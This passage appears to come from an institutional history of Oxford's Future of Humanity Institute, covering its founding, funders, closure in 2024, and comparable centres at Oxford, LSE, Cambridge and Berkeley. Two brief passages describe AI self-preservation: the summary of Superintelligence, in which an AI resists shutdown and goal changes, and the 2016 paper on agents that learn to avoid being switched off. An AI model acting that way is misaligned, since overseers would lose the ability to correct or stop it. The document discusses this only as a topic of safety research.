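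The organisers also asked conference participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100, as *Future of Humanity Institute Technical Reports* explains. People who choose to attend a conference on catastrophe may well be more worried than most, so their guesses are weak evidence about the dangers. But the published survey gave later writers figures to quote and dispute.

In September 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. It covered advanced nanotechnology alongside asteroid impacts and nuclear war. A lecturer could now set one book for the whole subject, and readers who took asteroids seriously would also come across the stranger topics. This is framing in Frickel and Gross's sense, and the established topics made the others somewhat more respectable.

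A new field also needs to show that its questions have answers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg did this with a paper on very small probabilities, which they applied to the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. A safety report gives the chance of a disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

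*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

For example, a report might put the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If one in a thousand such reports contains a serious mistake, and the chance of disaster would be one in 100,000 if this report did, the second term is 0.001 × 0.00001, or one in 100 million. The total is then about eleven times the figure in the report. These numbers are invented. The formula shows that a very small estimate is only as good as the argument behind it, not that accelerators are dangerous. Physicists and risk analysts can use this point whatever they think of transhumanism.

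Sandberg describes the institute's general method as growing neglected topics in a greenhouse and then letting them go. In 2012 its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped start a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge and became its first executive director. Once a second university employed people to work on the subject, the field no longer depended entirely on Bostrom's ability to raise money.

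The same method produced much less for whole brain emulation, the idea of copying the structure of a brain into software. The institute held a workshop on it in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap in 2008. Sandberg is proud of the results but says that the field remained small and specialised, and the follow-up workshop took place only in 2023. A workshop and a founding text were not enough by themselves to create a large field. Catastrophic risk research could also draw on existing specialists, and AI had an industry that was about to grow very fast.

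### From a chapter to a bestseller

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts and wrote related papers. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference mainly about AI and gave attendees an early version of the manuscript. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

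A second conference followed in December 2012, alongside the annual meeting of researchers who wanted to build machines with general intelligence. In September 2013 the institute hosted another, on the philosophy and theory of AI, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the keynote. By the time *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Bostrom had been presenting its subject to people with technical knowledge of AI for more than three years and had become known to them.

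The book's central argument begins with a machine that could improve its own design and might soon become far more capable than people. High intelligence can serve almost any goal, so such a machine would not automatically share human values. Most goals would also give it the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and preventing anyone from changing its goal. A very capable system with a badly chosen goal could therefore do enormous harm without malice. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine designed to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories. Any step of the argument could be wrong, because self-improvement might be slow, for instance, or engineers might find reliable ways of giving machines acceptable goals.

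Oxford contributed to the book mainly by giving Bostrom time to write it. His only duty at the university was to run the institute (Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*), whereas a lecturer with a full teaching load would have struggled to spend five years on one argument. The institute also supplied colleagues who could criticise the drafts. Oxford University Press published the book, so readers saw Oxford's name as both the author's employer and the publisher. The press belongs to the university, but its decision to publish was not a judgement by the Philosophy Faculty.

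The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought it important, though Bostrom and Sandberg had both lodged in Parfit's house. In *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'*, the University of Oxford celebrated Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom in *The New Yorker*.

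Many prominent AI researchers were unimpressed by warnings about powerful AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another researcher compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. At the time, AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. The objection that powerful AI was too far away to discuss looks much weaker now. The objection that nobody could know what goals such machines would have was stronger, because it did not depend on when they would arrive.

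Practitioners also doubted that AI safety involved any real science. Partly in reply, the institute's researchers began to publish at AI conferences. In 2016 its researcher Stuart Armstrong and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau presented a paper on "safely interruptible agents". They had turned one of the worries in *Superintelligence* into a mathematical problem, so computer scientists could review the work. Some AI systems learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. If a person keeps switching one off before it reaches its reward, it may learn to avoid being switched off. Armstrong and Orseau worked out conditions under which interruptions would not teach a system to do this, and showed that one common learning method already met them.

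In the same quarter, the Future of Humanity Institute announced it had hired the machine-learning researcher Jan Leike and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The political scientist Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to start a programme on the governance of AI. The programme became the institute's largest team and later left Oxford to become an independent organisation.

### What the institute began and what it joined

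Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* applied the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought, and was not meant to be deeply original. Yudkowsky and MIRI had been developing many of those ideas outside universities for years. In his book, Ough treats Bostrom's decision to write with Yudkowsky as the moment when Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia. Their chapter on the ethics of AI appeared in a Cambridge University Press handbook, which Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, would have found hard to get into alone.

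Bostrom had also written some of his most influential papers before the institute was founded, including the one on existential risk and a 2003 paper on whether we live in a computer simulation. Others were already known for their work when they joined. The Oxford Martin School's announcement *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) credits the institute's researchers with originating or pioneering a list of concepts that includes nanotechnology and the "great filter". Drexler had popularised nanotechnology 25 years before he joined. The economist Robin Hanson, an associate of the institute, proposed the great filter in 1998 to explain why nobody has detected aliens. The announcement may be right about the researchers, but a hurried reader would think these concepts were developed at the institute.

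Outside sources also correct the record of who started or ran some shared projects. Sandberg lists the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which began in November 2006 and led to the forum LessWrong, among the institute's early outreach, while the *Timeline* names Hanson as its founder and mentions support from the institute. In January 2015, a meeting in Puerto Rico brought AI safety to the attention of many leading AI researchers. A separate organisation ran it, and it helped launch a research programme with Musk's money, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Will Artificial Intelligence Bring Us Utopia or Dystopia*. Researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute took part and won $1.8 million from the programme.

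Ough's article praises the institute for its early practical work on AI and notes that Leike later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Leike did that work with colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI after leaving the institute. Employing him early in his career was a real but much smaller contribution by the institute.

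The institute has a better claim to credit for the steps that needed an organiser, such as the 2008 conference and the first systematic surveys of when AI researchers expected human-level machines. It also produced some new concepts that other people use, including the "unilateralist's curse", from a paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Tom Douglas. Suppose ten laboratories each know how to make a dangerous virus, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish the recipe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas recommend that people in this position defer to the group or, better, build institutions that let them decide together.

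### The accounts

The institute's main funders changed completely after *Superintelligence*:

| Funder | Date | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Setting up and running the institute |
| Oxford Martin School | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | Effects of future technology |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Risks from insurers' shared models |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.8m | Various |
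| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | Reserves and new staff |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3m | AI, biosecurity and recruitment |

The Oxford Martin School's 2018 announcement says its support ended in 2015, but its page *The Future of Humanity Institute* says direct funding stopped in 2012. The second grant probably explains the difference, because it came through a separate programme that Bostrom directed from 2011 to 2014. That programme also produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk from automation.

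Amlin, a company that sells insurance to insurers, was worried that the whole industry relied on the same few catastrophe models, so that one error could harm many companies at once. The institute's researchers devised a way to score this risk. Sandberg found the work useful but not a natural fit, and Ough says the institute had to do it for the money.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, takes its approach from effective altruism and gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When Open Philanthropy (2017) announced its first large grant to the Future of Humanity Institute, the institute was spending about £1 million a year and had £327,000 in reserves. The grant added £1 million to those reserves, so the institute could offer people jobs without waiting to hear about a research grant. The institute said it would depend less on the large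 academic grants that provided much of its income.

Those grants are missing from Sandberg's breakdown for 2005 to 2016, which attributes 60% of the funding to the Martin School and 20% each to Amlin and private donors. The four sums in the table roughly match those shares, with the School supplying £2.5 million of about £4.2 million. But they leave out the EU's money for enhancement research, a European Research Council grant of €2 million and $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, so the School's share must have been lower than 60%.

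Adding the two Open Philanthropy awards brings the total in the table to about £19.1 million, of which Open Philanthropy accounts for £14.9 million, or 78%, and the Martin School for 13%. This somewhat overstates Open Philanthropy's share, because the 2018 figure was a maximum. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* records that $12.25 million (roughly £9.5 million) of that award was committed and that the rest depended on successful hiring. Using the committed amount and adding about £3 million for the European and Future of Life grants lowers the share to a little over 60%. Including a further £1.3 million that Good Ventures reports for young scholars would raise it slightly.

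So the largest funder's share may not have grown very much, depending on how one counts, but the sums involved grew far more. The Martin School had given about £2.5 million over nine years, while Open Philanthropy offered up to £4.5 million a year for three years, more than four times the institute's budget in 2017. The institute's largest funder was also no longer part of its own university.

### Forty people in a small building

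Open Philanthropy had some doubts about the institute even when it made the 2017 grant. It thought that much of the institute's best work came from Bostrom, who gave junior researchers little guidance, so more money might not produce proportionately more results. It also thought the institute had rather limited expertise in machine learning and biotechnology. These criticisms deserve attention because they came from a funder that admired the institute. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had written reports with the institute's staff in 2014, and the staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's page before it went online.

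The institute grew quickly. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, and some research meetings ran out of seats. People could set up their own groups and run them fairly independently. One group worked on biological risks and another on the ethics of future populations. Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, appeared in March 2020, by which time the biological risks group had already warned colleagues to prepare to work from home.

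Sandberg admits that the institute did not manage this growth well. It had few planning meetings and little formal structure, which suited four researchers much better than 40. Most staff had contracts of two or three years, and only about 30% were offered the chance to stay on. In his view, the short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual people, because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. They also left the movement short of secure academic posts.

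The 2018 award was the largest donation in the Philosophy Faculty's history. Open Philanthropy promised £6 million up front and made further funding conditional on hiring staff. But according to Sandberg, much of the money went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring, and then froze hiring from 2020.

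## What a host university can demand: the closure of two Oxford institutes

The Future of Humanity Institute had millions of pounds when its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, stopped it from hiring staff or raising funds from 2020 onwards. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, a younger and more conventional centre in the same faculty, closed fifteen months later without any public quarrel.

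A host has this much control because a centre is usually not a separate legal entity. The host controls the centre's hiring, grants and contracts, and provides its rooms and equipment.

### The host's powers in use

Bostrom could choose the people he wanted, but the faculty had to appoint them. Sandberg writes that senior researchers whose discipline belonged to another faculty were nearly impossible to hire. Insisting on conventional academic backgrounds also kept out some candidates from under-represented groups. Oxford's pay scale applied to everyone. In *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Ough's chapter about the institute, Bostrom recalls a recruit with a Yale law doctorate who began as an unpaid intern doing office chores and became a junior administrator on very little money.

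Donors' money also has to pass through the host university. Sandberg reports that after both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. At five minutes an email, that would be about 26 hours of work.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the institute's researchers set up a forecasting service that reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led it, wanted to add medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and philanthropists offered to fund the work. According to Ough, the university found the grant too complicated to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. A university has good reason to be careful, since it is responsible for how it spends a grant and whom it pays. But its checks suit research that can wait two months, and Kulveit was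 trying to warn governments about a second wave.

The faculty could close the institute without dismissing anyone, because its researchers were on short contracts that the faculty only had to stop renewing. These contracts had also let Bostrom part with researchers who did not fit.

A host university's control over rooms and equipment matters less until relations break down. In 2021 the institute moved from the offices it had shared with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics to Trajan House, a building on the edge of the city that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. University employees were not allowed to use the building's nap room. In 2022 the institute lost the ability to update its own website. When it closed, staff had to hand back their computers, and the university told the building's other occupants to keep out of the empty office.

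### From the freeze to the closure

Relations were poor before the freeze, and several former staff told Ough that they worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. In 2019 staff brainstormed what might destroy the institute, and many suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

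The freeze, which began in late 2020, stopped the institute from taking on staff or research scholars and from seeking new funding, although the two sides sometimes negotiated exceptions.

A hiring freeze does far more damage to a centre with short contracts than to an ordinary department. Suppose that all 40 people at the institute's peak had contracts of two and a half years, so that 16 contracts ended each year. By Sandberg's estimate, about 30% of people received an offer to stay, so the institute would need roughly eleven new people a year to remain the same size. A department of 40 philosophers who each stay for 40 years would need one new person a year. This turnover may also explain why the faculty's administrators found the institute such hard work.

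The institute shrank quickly. Its largest team left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. In August 2021 the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned. By June 2022 the institute had no more staff than in 2017. That month it also lost Tanya Singh, a senior administrator who had at times worked 21 or 22 hours a day. The faculty sent a part-time replacement.

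Senior staff considered appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on directing research. They also discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university. They asked Open Philanthropy, their largest donor, to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. Some suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, but Ough does not confirm this. The senior staff could have left Oxford, as their colleagues in AI governance had, but they valued the connection too much.

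Two scandals followed within a few months. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, had planned to give large sums to longtermist causes. In the summer of 2022, people from Trajan House, including some of the institute's staff, travelled back and forth to his base in the Bahamas. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that autumn, and it emerged that he had defrauded his customers.

The other scandal concerned Bostrom himself. In 1996, when he was 23, he wrote to the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racist slur to illustrate how others would hear this claim. By his account, he apologised within 24 hours. In January 2023 he learned that Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, was likely to publish the email. He published it first, with a statement calling it "disgusting" and repudiating it completely. In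 the statement, he attributed some differences in people's cognitive abilities to unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare. He did not say whether genes also contributed to differences between groups, writing only that this was not his area of expertise. That answer angered many readers, and one of the institute's former members told Ough that the apology was "insensitive".

The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. His staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, but it refused to discuss this with anyone except Bostrom, the director. In August 2023 a representative of the university told Bostrom that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and accepted that his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

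Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, one of the institute's AI researchers, heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer.

### What Oxford said

Oxford has published two short statements on the closure. In one, given to Cherwell for *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, it called the closure a "difficult decision", said that the institute had made an important contribution and thanked the research team. In the other, printed in the Oxford Times, it said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It also recognised the institute's contribution to "this emerging field" and said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue the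 work.

Both statements are courteous, and neither criticises the subject or the people. But they don't mention the freeze or say what was wrong with the institute's structure or why Oxford closed it instead of moving it. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a post from the philosophy news site Daily Nous, pointed out at the time that nobody had made the reasons for the freeze public. Ough later sent the university a detailed list of questions and received the second statement in reply.

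Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had privately given him one further reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university said no. Oxford has not disputed his account.

A university may have good reasons for saying so little, since an employer should not discuss its staff in the newspapers. But as a result, almost all the detailed evidence, including the evidence against the institute, comes from people who worked there.

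### Explanations for the closure

Any explanation has to account for both the freeze in late 2020 and the refusal to renew contracts in late 2023.

| Explanation | Who supports it | Does it fit the freeze? | Does it fit the end of the contracts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and rigid administration | Bostrom, Sandberg | In part | In part |
| Poor relations and management | Ó hÉigeartaigh, Cotton-Barratt, Sandberg | Yes | Yes |
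| Different measures of good work | Bowerman | Yes | Yes |
| Damage to reputation | Some outside observers | No, the scandals came later | Possibly |

Bostrom described "a pressure to conform" followed by "death by bureaucracy", in remarks to *The Guardian* quoted by the Oxford Times. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation". The 308 emails and the lost Covid grant show that the administration was slow. But slow procedures affect everyone in a faculty, so they don't by themselves explain the decision to freeze this institute. The reason Oxford gave Bostrom comes close to the same explanation, told from the university's side. By Ough's account, the institute had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. A small group of philosophers with students to teach could reasonably object to running an organisation of that size whose work they were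 not trained to judge. That is a good argument for limiting the institute's growth or asking it to find another home, but a weaker one for banning fundraising, because new grants could have helped to pay for administrators.

The evidence for poor relations is stronger, mainly because much of it comes from the institute's friends. Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He was describing its earlier years, so the problem was not new in 2020. Some of the offences were minor. The faculty reproved staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty ended up paying the monthly bill. Lapses like these would not by themselves close an institute, but a faculty that has chased up many of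 them has less patience when the institute asks for an exception.

In his resignation letter, which he showed to Ough, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Cotton-Barratt had sent the letter to Bostrom, the staff and a few allies, but it also reached the faculty. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said that it had set the institute back by about a year. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, was harsher, telling Ough that stubbornness may suit a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a deeply political setting.

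Sandberg's admissions are the most telling because his report otherwise defends the institute. He concedes that it "did not invest enough in university politics" and that several of its messages to other parts of Oxford were serious missteps. In a personal reflection, quoted in the LessWrong thread *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, he compares Oxford to a coral reef where odd fish can hide in nooks. He says the institute "grew too big for its hole" and had to either enlarge it, which upset the neighbours, or remain exposed to predators.

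Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought that philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, which other scholars would cite, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The gap widened as the institute came to rely less on academic grants and more on donors who attached fewer conditions to their money. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers seemed to have a low opinion of the institute, though this is a second-hand impression.

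People outside the faculty disagreed about the quality of the research. Cremer thought much of it was poor and possibly harmful. She objected to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks, because the same institutions and incentives may be producing several of them. Seth Baum, who works at another think tank on catastrophic risk, thought the institute had backed up its public prominence with significant research, unlike some famous commentators on the same subjects. Whatever the quality of the research, a faculty that judges work by journal papers would have had trouble crediting the institute for a policy briefing or a forecasting website.

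The dates make reputation the easiest explanation to test. FTX collapsed about two years after the freeze, and Bostrom published his old email a little later, so neither can have caused the freeze. They could still have affected the final decision. Bostrom was suspended for about seven months while the institute badly needed someone to negotiate for it, and any faculty or college thinking of taking it in would have had to consider the headlines. But the university cleared Bostrom and told him that the email had played no part. That evidence is useful but not decisive, because an institution might say so whatever the truth was.

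At a gathering in a pub after the institute closed, Toby Ord called its death "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. He was probably right. The institute grew faster than a small faculty could administer and neglected the relationships that might have won it more help, which explains the freeze reasonably well. The freeze then drove away the people who might have rescued the institute, and the scandals made a rescue harder. The least certain part is how much the philosophers' opinion of the research mattered, but a comparison with another Oxford institute allows a partial test.

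### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute should have been safe if Oxford's philosophers mainly objected to work that did not look like philosophy, because it published in the right journals. It opened in January 2018 to study how people can do the most good. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, it started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. It had the same largest funder as the Future of Humanity Institute and covered much of the same subject matter, but it operated like an academic department. Its founding director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. Her successor, Vivalt, was an economist who took leave from a post at the University of Toronto to do the job, as she explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

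The Global Priorities Institute's closing page lists dozens of papers. The institute's staff published in *Ethics*, *The Journal of Philosophy*, *Noûs* and *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, which are among the best philosophy journals. It also held 20 academic workshops and ran a training programme whose economists went on to universities such as MIT, Stanford and Chicago. An earlier institute page lists several eminent academics alongside the staff, including the Nobel laureate economist Michael Kremer and Jeff McMahan, who then held Oxford's chair of moral philosophy.

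Some of the papers attacked ideas that the institute's supporters cherished. David Thorstad's "High Risk, Low Reward" challenged the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In a simple version of the problem, humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in every century. The expected number of centuries it will survive is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, or 4. If people removed all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, the total would be 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² and so on, or 5. The gain is exactly one century at any constant rate of risk, so believing that the danger is greater does not make removing it now more valuable. To reach an astronomical figure, a longtermist has to argue that the risk will later fall to a very low level.

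Philosophers can check this argument, like Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, without caring about the movement. It would be hard to find a centre on this subject whose work was easier for academics to understand and assess.

In his 2025 book, Ough wrote that the Global Priorities Institute had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. The institute closed at the end of July that year. On its closing page, it said that a community of interested researchers would continue the work, but it gave no reason for the closure, and neither it nor Oxford appears to have given one elsewhere.

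Funding problems may have contributed to the closure, but there is little sign of them. Some time after February 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants to the institute, totalling £2,395,000, for its operating costs. The grants show continuing support, but not that anyone had promised funding after 2025. Other possibilities include a decision by the faculty, the lack of a new director and a plan by the staff to move elsewhere. No public evidence favours any of these over the others.

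The Global Priorities Institute published in leading journals and still closed, so legibility does not guarantee an institute's survival. Bowerman may still be right about the Future of Humanity Institute, because the two institutes could have closed for different reasons. The Global Priorities Institute had no publicly known hiring freeze and no public dispute with its host. Its respectability may have helped it avoid such conflicts, but it lasted seven and a half years, compared with more than eighteen for the less conventional Future of Humanity Institute.

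Both institutes were vulnerable because they were layers on top of the faculty's ordinary work, in Jappe and Heinze's sense, and depended on outside money. Established professors give up nothing when such a layer is added, and few of them lose anything when it is removed. Institutes that have nothing to do with effective altruism or research on the future are vulnerable in the same way. Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026) reports that University College London decided to close an interdisciplinary centre for the arts and humanities in July 2026 because it was not financially sustainable.

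### Where the work went

When the Future of Humanity Institute closed, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2024) hoped its ideas would live on at the many places it had helped inspire. He named four, including the Global Priorities Institute.

The others have done better, and so have several organisations he did not name. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which Sandberg calls a great success, had already been independent for three years. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism who had worked at the Global Priorities Institute, went to Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and has no tie to the university. According to Ough's book, Ord is at Forethought too, but according to Ough's magazine article, he works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin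 School. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Jan Leike led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, and dozens of other former staff work for AI companies, think tanks and governments.

Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty of Philosophy, promising a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that Oxford meant it as a replacement, with entirely new staff and much more respect for classical philosophy, though Oxford has not said so. But the announcement counts against the idea that the faculty thought large questions about AI unworthy of philosophers, since it was apparently willing to host work on them in an organisation that it liked better.

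People who leave a university gain most in speed. An independent institute can hire an engineer this month, pay a market salary, and accept a grant as soon as its own trustees agree. Kulveit's forecasts would have needed all of this. The institute also avoids having one discipline judge another, as when philosophers must approve biologists. Sandberg's praise for the Centre for the Governance of AI suggests that a team with money and a clear subject can do well on its own. But he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can know how the team would have done in a more accommodating faculty.

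Independence also brings losses, which are harder to see at first. An independent institute cannot award doctorates, and Morgan and colleagues' work on hiring suggests that ideas spread widely through the students a department trains. Many research grants are open only to universities and similar bodies. Outside academics no longer sit on the institute's appointment panels, which saves time but removes people who might have asked awkward questions. Researchers who join AI companies gain access to the most advanced systems but give up their standing as outsiders, which the mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society had taken care to protect.

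A university also shelters unusual work. Bostrom argued this in a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints. He complained of a thousand meetings and a thousand rules, but wrote that Oxford's "magisterial inefficiency" left hiding places where fragile things could grow. He also wrote that the institute's "unusual proclivities" were safe from ridicule in a town where people still wear mortar boards. He no longer thinks this protection is worth the trouble, and told Ough he had had his fill of academia.

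### A new group in London

Some of his former neighbours disagree. In *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, Weinberg (2026) reported in October that the London School of Economics had launched a Global Priorities Research Group, led by Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, two philosophers from the Global Priorities Institute. The group started with $5.3 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. At about $1.30 to the pound, that is roughly £4 million, the same amount with which the Global Priorities Institute began. Moskovitz and Tuna's money had also paid for much of the work at both Oxford institutes, so they were still interested in the subject after the closures.

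LSE says the group's purpose is to help individuals and institutions decide how to allocate resources. It will focus mainly on the large-scale effects of transformative AI. It will also study how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and possibly artificial beings, and more basic questions about value and rational choice.

The group sits inside LSE's Centre for Philosophy of Natural and Social Science, so an established centre stands between it and the department. It closely follows the more conventional of the two Oxford models, as its first job advertisement, *2 x Research Officers*, shows. Applicants need a doctorate in philosophy or another relevant discipline, and a record of publishing in top journals or the potential for one. The ability to work on transformative AI is "desirable but not essential". The researchers must spend at least half their time on the group's agenda, and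 can spend the rest on work that might help them get a permanent job in an ordinary department.

This arrangement addresses several of the problems at the Future of Humanity Institute. Two researchers are much easier to administer than 40, four-year contracts mean less frequent hiring, and the group and its host will judge work in much the same way. The arrangement can't protect the group from whatever ended the Global Priorities Institute, since outsiders don't know the cause.

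PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists two former members of that institute, Greaves and Christian Tarsney, as speakers at the group's first workshop on 16 and 17 December 2026. Greaves is still at Oxford, while Tarsney is now at the University of Toronto, where he also belongs to a new project on artificial consciousness. The two research officers should start in London in September 2027, with funding for both until 2031.

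## Other ways of placing a centre: Cambridge, Berkeley and Stanford

The LSE group copies an Oxford design, but other universities had already put similar work in quite different places. The five designs below date from between 2012 and 2026.

| Centre | Founders | Host | Known funders | What its staff publish | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Huw Price, Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn | A humanities research centre, then the Institute for Technology and Humanity | Tallinn, Future of Life Institute | Papers on volcanoes, climate, nuclear war and AI | Open |
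| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Price and colleagues | The same institute | Leverhulme Trust | Work on the ethics and effects of AI | Open, near the end of its first grant |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Berkeley AI Research Lab | Mainly Open Philanthropy | Technical papers at AI conferences | Open |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Stephen Luby, Paul Edwards and students | Center for International Security and Cooperation | Mainly Open Philanthropy | Conference proceedings, papers on AI and security | Holds a yearly symposium |
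| Artificial Consciousness Initiative, Toronto | Andrew Lee | Department of Philosophy | Longview Philanthropy | Too new to say | Hiring |

### Cambridge: the name before the money

Price, Rees and Tallinn announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in November 2012. Price was a philosophy professor at Cambridge, Rees was Britain's Astronomer Royal, and Tallinn was a programmer who had helped to build Skype. In their founding statement, they said they hoped to direct a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and scientific reputation towards giving humanity a long-term future. Movements often use a university's prestige but seldom say so this openly. The centre had no premises or long-term funding, so the founders had little else to work with.

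The announcement attracted press coverage. Whitehead opened *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* with supercomputers destroying their creators and a man-made virus wiping out life on Earth, and admitted that both sounded like Hollywood plots. She wrote that 26 scientists had signed on to support the centre, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the geneticist George Church, and took their calibre as a sign of how seriously people were treating the subject.

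The advisers had almost no research from the centre to judge, so their involvement shows only that they thought the question worth asking. Their 26 opinions were also not all independent, since some advisers, such as Hawking and the economist Partha Dasgupta, worked at the same university as Price and Rees.

The centre had famous advisers, but funding took longer to secure. In January 2013 the founders and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute applied to the European Research Council for a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Dasgupta as one of its leaders. The grant would have paid for a research team for five years. Nine months after the launch, the bid had passed two rounds but the council had not made a final decision, and the centre still had no research team. Meanwhile, Tallinn donated enough for lectures, workshops and more grant-writing, and Cambridge's Centre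 for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities agreed to host the new centre. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh managed it while still working for the Oxford institute, which used some of Tallinn's money to hire part-time help.

Three years after the launch, a much larger sum went to a second centre. The Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million over ten years for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015). Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped to develop the proposal at the first centre. Price became director, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. The new centre had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and the grant would pay for about ten postdoctoral researchers across the four universities.

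The Leverhulme Trust is a general funder of research, so its decision is better evidence of academic acceptance than Tallinn's gift, but it is less clear what the Trust was accepting. Writing for people already worried about AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the centre would have long-term safety "at its core" and a broader remit than the first centre, which was concerned with catastrophe and superintelligence. According to the news release he attached, the centre would explore the opportunities and challenges of AI, "both short and long term". These descriptions are compatible, but a funder with no interest in superintelligence could have supported the centre on the basis of the second.

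### Where the Cambridge centres stand

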